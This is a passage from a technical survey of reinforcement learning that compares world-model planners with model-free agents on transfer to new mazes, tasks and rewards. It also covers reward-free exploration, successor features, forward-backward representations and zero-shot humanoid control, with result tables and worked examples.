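PLDM, the goal-image planner, avoids part of Hamrick and colleagues' dilemma because it has no policy or value function that could fail in a new maze. Sobal and colleagues compared it with five model-free methods on 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. All six methods learned from recorded observations and actions without rewards.

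Four of the model-free methods train policies that take the goal as an input. HILP instead learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and trains a policy to move in any chosen direction through that space.

In the maze experiment, a small mass moves through a four-by-four grid of cells, some of which are walls. The agent sees the maze from above and receives its own velocity. Sobal and colleagues recorded random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, keeping each dataset at a million transitions regardless of the number of mazes. They then tested every method on 40 new mazes, with the start and goal at least three cells apart.

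PLDM navigated new mazes even after training on only five, while the model-free methods mostly failed. For agents trained on five mazes, Sobal and colleagues also counted how many cells differed between each test maze and the most similar training maze. As this number grew, the model-free methods got worse, but PLDM continued to do well. When trained and tested on one fixed maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, so the model-free methods could learn this kind of navigation but usually could not transfer it to a new layout.

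This is the strongest result for model-based agents among these comparisons, but the agents differed in more than planning. PLDM's maze network represents its latent state as a 26-by-26 grid, and its dynamics model applies the same small filters everywhere across it. If the filters learn how a wall stops the mass in one corner of a maze, they can apply the same rule in any other. The model-free methods used standard networks from other researchers' code. A comparison with a policy network that also used such a grid would show how much of the advantage came from the architecture.

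This architecture may be suitable because the dynamics are local. A wall only affects a mass right next to it, so small filters can capture the rule. The best route may depend on walls at the far end of the maze, so a policy network has to combine information from across the maze. This supports the argument that dynamics can be easier to learn than a policy, at least in mazes. But the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied also had a grid-shaped network, and it learned to form routes without an explicit model. A suitable model-free architecture might therefore do better than those in this experiment.

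The mazes were also small and looked alike, and every test task was to reach a given position. Success in these mazes is consistent with MuZero's failure on unseen Procgen mazes, where the agent had to learn from rewards and depended on a learned policy and value function. It suggests that a model is more useful in a new layout when the planner doesn't need a learned policy or value function.

### Good data and bad data in a familiar layout

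The other environment has two rooms joined by a door, and the layout never changes. The agent starts in one room and must reach a point in the other within 200 steps. In the first test, Sobal and colleagues gave every method 3 million transitions from long trajectories, about 35 percent of which passed through the door. In another, they used the same amount of data but kept each trajectory inside one room. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three seeds:

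| Method | How it acts | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | Moves in a chosen direction through its latent space | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | One policy sets subgoals and another reaches them | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | Follows a policy trained with a goal-dependent value function | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | Follows a policy trained to favour states that lead to the goal | 89.3 | 14.7 |
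| GCBC | Imitates recorded actions that led to a goal | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | Plans with a latent dynamics model | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM, the planner, came last when good data was plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good trajectories because it learns only the dynamics, while the other methods can also learn from the behaviour. PLDM is also about 100 times slower, so there is little reason to prefer it for a fixed layout with good data.

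When no training trajectory crossed between the rooms, most methods' success rates fell sharply. The goal-conditioned methods choose their training goals from later points in the same trajectory, so they were never trained to reach a goal in the other room. PLDM's dynamics model can in principle join two recorded stretches into a new route, but it had no examples of movement through the door. PLDM's success rate was 34.4 percent, only somewhat better than HIQL's 26.3 percent, which varied widely between seeds. HILP still succeeded every time, so a method can combine parts of different trajectories without planning.

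The results were similar when Sobal and colleagues cut the trajectories to 16 steps, although the longest routes take about 90. The goal-conditioned methods failed, while HILP and PLDM did well. HILP and PLDM were also the most robust when the recorded agent moved at random and so stayed near its starting point. Trained on only a few thousand transitions, PLDM still succeeded nearly half the time and did better than all the model-free methods, including HILP, which needed more data than the rest.

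The comparison across dataset sizes probably favors PLDM somewhat, because in the two-room tests Sobal and colleagues tuned its learning rate and the weights of its loss terms for each dataset, but ran the model-free methods with one learning rate and mostly default settings throughout. However, PLDM used the same type of encoder as the other methods in these tests, so the encoder cannot explain the differences.

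HILP handled missing door crossings perfectly but failed in new mazes, which shows that success under one kind of difficulty need not carry over to another. One likely reason is that its latent distances reflect the number of steps between two places, which a moved wall can change completely. PLDM's dynamics model depends on what happens near the agent, which changes much less.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

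A planner should be best suited to tasks where the reward changes but the dynamics stay the same. Sobal and colleagues tested this by having PLDM and HILP agents trained on good two-room data escape a pursuer, without further training. The pursuer always took the shortest path toward the agent, and an episode counted as a success if the pursuer never came within 1.4 pixels of the agent during 100 steps. PLDM reversed the sign of its planning cost, and HILP reversed the direction in which it moved through its latent space. The other methods could not be tested because their policies accept only goal locations.

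PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the pursuer. This reversed their ranking on reaching goals, where, with the same training data, HILP had succeeded 100 percent of the time and PLDM 79.6 percent. Looking ahead probably helped PLDM, because a policy that always heads directly away from a pursuer can trap itself in a corner. However, the evidence is limited because it covers only one new task and one model-free competitor.

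Anand and colleagues ran a harder test on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. In its ML-10 and ML-45 benchmarks, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempts tasks with new reward functions, such as picking up an object instead of pushing it. The agents trained from camera images for 50 million frames. The table gives their success rates in percent on the training tasks, on the new tasks without further training, and on the new tasks after 10 million frames of fine-tuning.

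| Benchmark | Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| ML-10 | New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| ML-10 | New tasks, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| ML-45 | Training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| ML-45 | New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| ML-45 | New tasks, fine-tuned | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

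MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks in ML-45 and ML-10 but still failed most of the time. On ML-45, its advantage was roughly proportional to its advantage in training. MuZero's zero-shot success rate was 23 percent of its training success rate, compared with 19 percent for Q-learning. The corresponding figures on ML-10 were much further apart, at 27 and 8 percent, although MuZero's results there come from only two seeds. On ML-1, an easier benchmark where only the goal position was new, both agents succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time.

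Self-supervision was the most useful addition on Procgen, but it did not clearly improve zero-shot success on Meta-World. Reconstruction changed the zero-shot success rates by less than two points. On ML-10, the contrastive and self-predictive losses lowered MuZero's zero-shot success rate from 26.5 percent to 17.0 and 17.8 percent, respectively, and they also reduced its success on the training tasks.

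Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. MuZero's data came from behaviour aimed at the training tasks, so its model may be inaccurate elsewhere. Training on rewards and values may also favour features that matter only for those tasks. Adding a reconstruction loss had little effect, which counts somewhat against this second explanation, because that loss encourages the latent state to describe the whole image. They also note that the agent's memory covered only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to identify what a new task requires.

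In the pursuit test, Sobal and colleagues gave their planner the new objective, whereas MuZero had to infer it from recent images and rewards. MuZero's reward predictor, value function and policy had all been trained on other tasks. The zero-shot results on Meta-World therefore do not show how well its dynamics model would work for a planner given the new reward.

Fine-tuning gave the agents a chance to discover the reward. Both then learned faster than agents that started from scratch, so some of what they had learned carried over. MuZero finished well ahead of Q-learning on ML-10 but not on ML-45. Anand and colleagues suspect that exploration may be the main obstacle at this stage, since an agent that knows how the arm moves must still find out which movements earn a reward. They suggest letting the agent explore before it trains on any task, to make the model more widely accurate.

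## Experiments that reuse a model learned without rewards on new tasks

In reward-free pre-training, an agent explores an environment without a task reward and learns a world model from what it observes. It is then given a task, which it either attempts without further experience (zero-shot) or learns from a small amount of it (few-shot adaptation). Exploring without a task reward is intended to cover more of the environment than pursuing a single task would.

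### Rewarding an agent for novelty

Random actions seldom take an agent far from where it started. Most methods therefore give it an intrinsic reward, often called curiosity, for reaching situations it doesn't yet know well. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, added five small networks to an early version of Dreamer and called the result Plan2Explore. Each network predicts the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

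D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

Here K is 5, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The networks start with different random weights, so their predictions differ on unfamiliar transitions and converge as data accumulates.

A simpler method rewards prediction error, but an agent trained this way can get stuck repeating actions with random outcomes. Suppose one action tosses a coin that lands on 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent could keep earning a reward for tossing the coin forever. In Plan2Explore, all five networks learn to predict 0.5, so the reward for tossing the coin disappears.

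Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy in imagination, so it can head for places several steps away where the networks are likely to disagree. In a few-shot test on eight simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644 points, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience averaged 259.

### How the task reaches the model

In Plan2Explore's zero-shot test, the experimenter supplies a reward function and uses it to label all the stored exploration data. The agent trains a reward predictor on these labels and then trains a policy in imagination. This approach assumes that someone can compute the reward for old data, which is easy in a simulator but can be hard with only a robot's camera images. It also assumes that the agent reached some rewarding states while exploring.

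Sekar and colleagues compared this agent with a Dreamer agent that received task rewards throughout. In the few-shot test, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. The table gives average scores out of 1,000.

| Agent | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 342 | 155 |
| Prediction error as reward | 489 | 538 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
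| Dreamer with task rewards | 695 | 700 |

Zero-shot, Plan2Explore's average score was 81 percent of Dreamer's, and after few-shot adaptation it was 92 percent. Results varied widely between tasks. When a two-legged robot had to walk, Plan2Explore scored 911 zero-shot and Dreamer scored 966, but with a four-legged robot the scores were 183 and 921. On one task that involved turning an object with a finger, even random exploration did better than Plan2Explore.

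Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and on flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as well on these tasks as an agent trained on random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The experiment shows that broad coverage helps, but it does not compare a model-based agent with a model-free one.

If nobody can label the old data with rewards, the agent has to act in the environment and learn a reward predictor from the rewards it receives. This doesn't require a reward function in advance, but the agent can't learn to predict rewards until it has received one.

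A goal image avoids the reward function altogether. LEXA, the agent that Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, introduced, trains two policies in one world model. An explorer seeks disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, and an achiever practises reaching images that the agent has already seen. The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried the cosine similarity between latent states and a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images. The table shows success rates in percent:

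| Environment | Cosine similarity | Learned number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Poses of a two-legged robot | 73.1 | 36.7 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm with two blocks and bins | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 6.0 | 37.5 |

Cosine similarity works when the robot controls most of what the image shows. In the kitchen, an agent can make its image look much more like the goal just by moving its arm to the right place, so the achiever learned to match the arm and ignore the objects. Using a goal image therefore means choosing a distance instead of specifying a reward, and neither distance was best in all four environments.

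### Crossing two kinds of pre-training with two kinds of fine-tuning

To test whether the model itself helps, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, compared a MuZero agent that had a self-predictive loss with a Q-learning agent that had the same architecture. These agents are similar to the matched agents that Anand and colleagues compared on Procgen. Walker, Vértes and colleagues had both agents explore with random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and serves as the intrinsic reward.

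The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft that generates a new world for each episode. It has 22 achievements, and some depend on others. For example, the agent must gather materials before it can build a tool. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and it must also eat, drink and stay alive. After 150 million steps of exploration without task rewards, the agents had 1 million steps to learn the game.

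Crafter's score summarizes the success rates s₁ to s₂₂, in percent:

S = exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

This favours a broad range of achievements. With two achievements, a success rate of 50 percent on each would give a score of 50, while 100 percent on one and 0 percent on the other would give about 9.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
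| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent that was model-based throughout did far better than the others on both measures. It also slightly outscored DreamerV3, which reached 14.5 in 1 million steps without pre-training, although the pre-trained agent had the benefit of 150 million steps of exploration. Human experts score 50.5.

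The other rankings depend on the measure. Both agents with model-free fine-tuning scored higher than the agent without pre-training but finished with less reward. The score counts every episode in the million steps, so achievements that a pre-trained explorer unlocks early probably raise it, even if the agent never learns to collect them reliably.

In the mixed cases, the agent inherited only the encoder and the layers that predict rewards, values and policies from the encoder's output. Q-learning doesn't use MuZero's multi-step dynamics model, and a MuZero agent that followed a Q-learning explorer had to learn its dynamics model from scratch. Only the fully model-based agent kept a trained dynamics model. The model-based explorer also unlocked more achievements during pre-training, so better exploration may account for some of the fully model-based agent's advantage. The experiment didn't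 include a model-free agent trained from scratch, so its results don't show how much pre-training helped model-free agents.

### Which learned parts carry over

Walker and colleagues separated some of these effects by transferring parts of the model-based explorer one at a time, starting with the encoder alone. Adding the reward and value predictors made no difference, because they had learned to predict novelty and so were of little use in the game. Adding the policy prior and adding the dynamics model each improved performance, and together they accounted for most of the improvement over the encoder alone. The output layers that compute rewards, values and policies from predicted states contributed a little more.

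Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, ran a similar test with the second version of Dreamer. Their agents explored for up to 2 million frames, then had 100,000 frames to learn each of 12 tasks with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot or the Jaco robot arm. Across several exploration methods, keeping the pre-trained world model improved results the most, while keeping the value function always hurt. Keeping the policy helped with the legged robots but hurt with the arm, which earns a reward only near its target. A policy that has learned to keep moving somewhere new may carry the arm past the target.

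Without pre-training, Dreamer reached 28 percent of a fully trained agent's performance, and DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, reached 18 percent. Exploration based on disagreement raised DrQ-v2 to 39 percent, while Plan2Explore reached 77 percent. Rajeswar and colleagues' best agent, which kept only the useful pre-trained parts and also planned at decision time, reached 94 percent. The agents differ in more than their use of a model, but the size of the gap fits the explanation Rajeswar and colleagues give. They argue that much of what a model-free agent learned becomes outdated when the task arrives, because its policy and value function both depend on the intrinsic reward, while the dynamics stay the same.

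### When the new task comes with new objects

RoboDesk is a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer. Walker and colleagues let their agents explore it and then fine-tuned them on nine tasks with the same objects. The fully model-based agent learned faster than a MuZero agent trained from scratch, especially on harder tasks such as lifting a ball, but its final success rate was no better. The dynamics were the same during exploration and fine-tuning, which should be the best case for reusing a model. Walker and colleagues suggest that transfer was stronger in Crafter partly because its changing worlds gave the agent more varied experience.

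Some objects in the test tasks were new on Meta-World's ML-10 benchmark, where MuZero's zero-shot success had been low. The fully model-based agent had a small advantage over an agent trained from scratch for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames, and none after that. The agents that had explored without a model did worse than the one trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues think only knowledge of the arm carried over, and that this was not enough.

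Some changes in dynamics do less damage. Rajeswar and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained agents on robots with delayed actions, added noise and altered leg lengths, none of which were present during exploration. These agents still outperformed agents trained from scratch, also using 100,000 frames. With mild and medium changes to the four-legged robot, the pre-trained agent also outperformed a Dreamer agent trained on the altered robot for 1 million frames. This is few-shot adaptation, so the model could correct its dynamics during fine-tuning.

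### Choosing where and what to explore

When an agent can explore many versions of an environment, sampling them equally may leave the model inaccurate in the difficult ones. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, therefore developed WAKER, which chooses environments according to the model's estimated error. They start from regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return of the policy that looks best in the model. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, they prove that

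regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E[ TV error ]

TV is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next latent states. The proof applies the simulation lemma twice, to the best real policy and to the policy that is best in the model. Since the task is still unknown, the proof then replaces both with an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. The result assumes that the encoder loses nothing important and that the agent can find the best policy in its model. At γ = 0.99, the average error must be below about 0.0025 for the bound to rule anything out, but the bound gives a quantity to reduce without knowing the task.

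WAKER estimates this error from the disagreement of an ensemble. It picks a fifth of its training environments uniformly at random and favours environments with high disagreement for the rest. Rigter and colleagues tested it on robots crossing uneven ground and on Clean Up, a task where the agent pushes coloured blocks to target areas. They supplied the reward function after exploration and measured robustness as the average score on the worst 10 of 100 random environments. WAKER scored 0.71 on sorting blocks, compared with 0.40 for uniform sampling. It scored 818 with a two-legged robot walking over rough terrain, compared with 749 for uniform sampling.

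The benefit extended to some environments outside the training range. In Clean Up with one more block than the agent had seen in training, WAKER averaged 0.53 and uniform sampling averaged 0.33. However, WAKER did not improve a one-legged robot's performance on stairs. Training only on the most complex environment was a poor substitute for WAKER, scoring 0.24 on the sorting test. WAKER also needed a good exploration policy within each environment, since it scored almost zero on the same test when exploring with random actions.

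A robot at a desk that seeks only novelty can keep finding new ways to wave its arm without opening the drawer. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 compare pairs of images and pick the more interesting one, then trained a reward function on its choices. The agent first seeks states with high predicted interest, then gives more weight to ensemble disagreement once it reaches them. In RoboDesk and the dungeon game MiniHack, it interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did. But GPT-4's choices reflect human ideas about what drawers and keys are for, so this agent has a hint about likely tasks that a purely curious agent lacks.

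### Finding the reward or learning the dynamics

Anand and colleagues suspected that discovering the reward is the main obstacle in fine-tuning. Rajeswar and colleagues tested this by giving some agents a reward predictor already trained on labelled exploration data. This made little difference on the legged robots' tasks, where the reward changes with almost every movement, but it helped on the Jaco tasks.

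Rewards become harder to discover as tasks get longer. If a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, each from five actions, an agent acting at random finds it about once in 10 million attempts. *DISCOVER* (2025) makes the same general point about tasks that give a reward only on completion.

Even when Rajeswar and colleagues gave a planner both the pre-trained model and the reward predictor, its zero-shot performance was generally weak, and fine-tuning improved it considerably. They also measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions along good trajectories. The more the predictions changed, the worse the original model had performed relative to the fine-tuned one (a correlation of −0.62). This suggests that exploration had left gaps in the learned dynamics that mattered for the tasks, although a correlation over so few tasks is limited evidence. *InDRiVE* (2025), which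 applies reward-free pre-training to simulated driving, normally freezes the dynamics during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot fill such gaps.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found similar results. It tested 24 intrinsic rewards with DreamerV3 and two variants that do not reconstruct images. During exploration, a separate predictor learned the task rewards without affecting the agent's behaviour or its world model. On simulated robots with joint readings as input, many of the agents matched one trained on the task. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best agent reached only 51 percent of the task-trained agent's performance after 5 million steps of exploration.

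The Craftax agents had a reward label for everything they encountered, so missing labels don't explain the shortfall. They may never have reached the later achievements, in which case they had no data on the rewards or transitions there. On the five-by-five board, an agent that never visits B would have no data on its reward or its transition to B′. Poor coverage can therefore limit both the reward predictor and the dynamics model. It can also limit methods that compute a policy for a new reward without a world model. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some of these methods still rely on effective exploration.

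Few-shot adaptation in Craftax was more successful. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and stored data but replaced the policy, value function and reward predictor with untrained ones. The best agent used an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. After 500,000 steps on the task, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. An agent trained from scratch needed 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. Pre-training took 5 million steps and saved 2.6 million on this task, so at this rate it would reduce the total number of steps only if at least two tasks shared the model.

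Longer training in the model's imagination did not always help. It improved both zero-shot performance and later adaptation when the agents learned to control a two-legged robot from images. In Craftax, increasing training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but made adaptation worse. At 500,000 updates, adaptation was much worse and zero-shot performance had not improved further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate only in familiar situations and that the policy became too specialized to them.

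Some newer designs get the reward from outside the agent's own experience. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) makes the reward depend only on a symbolic part of the latent state, so a user can define a new reward over the same symbols without collecting more data. RAW-Dream, from *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), trains robot policies inside a model learned from task-free behaviour and uses an existing vision-language model to judge success. Agents using these designs don't have to search for a reward, but the learned dynamics still contain errors, and RAW-Dream needs an additional check to filter out unreliable rollouts.

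## Successor features and other reusable predictions of the future

An agent that has learned a world model without rewards still has to search for a plan or train a policy when it is given a task. Some agents avoid this step by predicting how often they will visit each state in the long run. They can then compute a policy's value under a new reward by multiplying these predictions by the reward in each state and adding up the results. The predictions leave out the reward, as a dynamics model does, but they assume a particular policy, as a value function does.

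### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. The successor representation of a policy is a table whose entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. If each visit to s′ brings a reward r(s′), the policy's value is

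V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′.

On the five-by-five board, a policy that circles through A returns there every five steps. M(A, A) is 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 2.44, and a reward of 10 per visit gives the familiar value of 24.4. If the reward drops to 4, the same entry gives the new value, 9.8, without further learning. M(A, B) is zero because this policy never goes from A to B, so if A stops yielding a reward, the table correctly gives the policy a value of zero at A. But it doesn't give the value of circling through B instead.

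The table satisfies a Bellman equation in which a visit to s′ replaces the reward. An agent can therefore learn the table by the same methods as a value function, from single transitions and without predicting whole trajectories.

### Successor features and a change of reward

A robot has too many possible states for such a table. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead described each transition by a short list of features φ, such as whether the agent picked up a certain type of object. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, then an action's value is the same weighted sum of discounted future features:

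ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

Here φ₁ describes the transition after action a, and the agent then follows policy π. The vector ψ contains the successor features, and w describes the task. When the reward changes, the agent only has to estimate a new w, which it can do by linear regression on observed rewards.

Suppose an agent on the board has learned two policies, one that circles through A and one that circles through B. One feature is 1 when the agent leaves A, and the other is 1 when it leaves B, so the original task has w = (10, 5). Neither policy runs into the edge. The agent is in the top row, in the cell between A and B, and has stored these successor features:

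| First action | Policy afterwards | ψ | Value if w = (10, 5) | Value if w = (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Circle through A | (2.20, 0) | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| East | Circle through A | (1.30, 0.90) | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| West | Circle through B | (0.90, 1.59) | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| East | Circle through B | (0, 3.32) | 16.6 | 16.6 |

With the original rewards, the agent should go west to A. If the reward at A falls from 10 to 7, the same stored numbers give a higher value for going east to B. Finding this takes eight multiplications, with no simulated steps and no training.

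### Combining stored policies

Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing actions generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Because it chooses again at each step, it can switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that in every state the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy if the estimated values are exact, and falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the estimates are wrong by up to ε.

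They also bounded how far this policy can fall short of the best policy for the new task:

Q* − Q^π ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Q* is the value under the best policy, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and each wⱼ describes a task for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. The possible loss therefore grows with the distance from the new task to the nearest trained one.

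For example, if the agent had stored only the policy for w = (10, 5), the new task (7, 5) would be at a distance of 3 from it. With exact values, the bound would allow a loss of 60. The agent would still go west and get a return of 15.4 instead of 16.6, a loss of about 1.2. The bound is very loose here, but the loss does depend on which tasks the agent trained on. A planner that had a perfect dynamics model and searched far enough ahead would lose nothing, however different the new reward was.

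In Barreto and colleagues' first experiment, the agent moved through four rooms and collected objects of three types on the way to a goal. The reward for each type changed every 20,000 steps, which gave 250 tasks in total. The successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well. All the agents kept learning during each task, so the experiment mainly tested how quickly they adapted.

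The second experiment came closer to a zero-shot test. A simulated two-joint arm trained on four of 12 target positions, and its performance also improved on the other eight. But its 12 features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, so the designers had supplied the features the test tasks needed. Neither experiment included an agent that planned with a learned model.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

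### One network for a whole family of tasks

Universal successor features use one network ψ(s, a, z) for a continuous family of policies, which scales better than storing a separate policy for each task. Here z is a task vector, and each policy takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. Training draws many values of z at random, so the agent learns to act for rewards that nobody has specified. When the agent is given a real task, it sets z to the fitted weights w.

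These methods need a way to choose the features. HILP takes φ from its latent space, where distances reflect the number of steps between states, and uses the direction of movement as z. A step from s to s′ earns a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z. To reach a goal, the agent points z from its current position in feature space toward the goal's position. HILP doesn't search at test time. Because its distances account for walls, heading straight for the goal in feature space can take the agent through a door.

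Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learned the features and the long-term predictions together. Their forward-backward (FB) representation approximates the discounted number of future visits to s′ by

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward network F summarizes where the policy for z leads after the agent takes action a in state s. The backward network B describes s′ as a destination, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data. Visit counts start at the next state.

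At test time, the agent turns a reward into behaviour as follows:

1. Take n states from the data and obtain the reward r(sᵢ) for each.
2. Average the backward vectors, weighted by reward: z_r = (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ).
3. In each state s, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

If the task is to reach a state g, the agent can simply use z = B(g).

This works because an action's value is the sum of the predicted visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. The sum over s′ of B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) is z_r, so the value of action a is F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z equals z_r, the policy takes the action with the highest value under that same policy. No change of action can improve it, so it is optimal.

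The networks learn from single transitions by minimizing

E[ (F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺))² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy for z would take there, and s⁺ is a random state from the data. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which are treated as constants during training. The last term raises the predicted number of visits to s′. The squared term makes predictions from s consistent with discounted predictions from s′.

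This training is circular because F predicts the results of policies that F defines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version, which predicts the future under the policy that collected the data and then derives a policy for each z from those predictions.

### How well the zero-shot methods work

The proof that FB gives an optimal policy for any reward assumes an exact factorization, which in continuous spaces would require infinitely long vectors. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested FB with vectors of 50 or 100 numbers against universal successor features with ten different choices of φ, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot.

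Under a strict definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent learns from transitions without rewards and must then act well for any reward without further learning or planning. This definition excludes world models with planners, although *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) counts them as another family of zero-shot methods. In the tests on the three simulated robots, the agents received 10,000 states labelled with rewards to compute their task vectors.

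FB averaged 81 percent of TD3's score across all tasks and datasets. TD3 is a model-free method, and it was trained separately for each task on the same data with reward labels. Laplacian features, which vary slowly along the agent's trajectories, came next at 74 percent. The other features, including those trained to predict the next state or the next latent state, gave inconsistent results. A representation that supports a good one-step model may therefore be a poor basis for successor features.

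Touati and colleagues show why the choice of features matters using a ring of n cases where the agent moves left or right. One feature per cell would let the agent reach any goal, but two are enough: cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n), where s is the cell number. Fitting a goal reward to these two features gives a wave that peaks at the goal and falls off on both sides, so the best policy is to take the shorter way round. Plain coordinates don't work this way in a two-dimensional maze, because a reward of the form ax + by can favour a direction but can't have its only peak in the middle.

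They also suggest why predicting one step ahead often gives poor features. When a robot moves only slightly at each step, the next state looks much like the current one, whatever the robot does. Differences between states become clearer over the longer periods that FB takes into account.

Later work has narrowed the gap between one-step and long-term prediction. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains features by predicting latent dynamics, with a regularizer. Its agent matched FB when the walker had to walk (780 points to 779) and beat it when the cheetah had to run (157 to 129). But FB scored almost twice as much when the walker had to flip (977 to 493). *TD-JEPA* (2025) instead predicts latent states over many steps and under many policies. It matched or outperformed earlier methods on 13 datasets, especially when learning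 from images.

A fitted task vector is not always the best one available. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that linear regression recovers the reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Otherwise, the agent optimizes an approximation. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) searches for a better task vector while the agent practises the task. This improved four zero-shot methods by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes. Some of the shortfall thus came from choosing the wrong policy within the family, but correcting it required new experience.

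### Controlling a humanoid body

The largest of these experiments also compares successor-based control directly with planning. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Their algorithm, FB-CPR, combines FB with a second objective that encourages each policy to visit states from about 29 hours of human motion recordings, which contain no actions or rewards. The agent collected 30 million steps of its own experience during training.

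The test covered 45 reward functions and 50 target poses:

| Method | Average reward | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, trained separately for each task | 249.7 | 98% |
| MPPI, planning with an oracle model | 178.5 | 73% |
| FB-CPR | 151.7 | 48% |
| FB-CPR, larger network | 179.9 | 66% |
| ASE, another zero-shot method | 105.7 | 22% |
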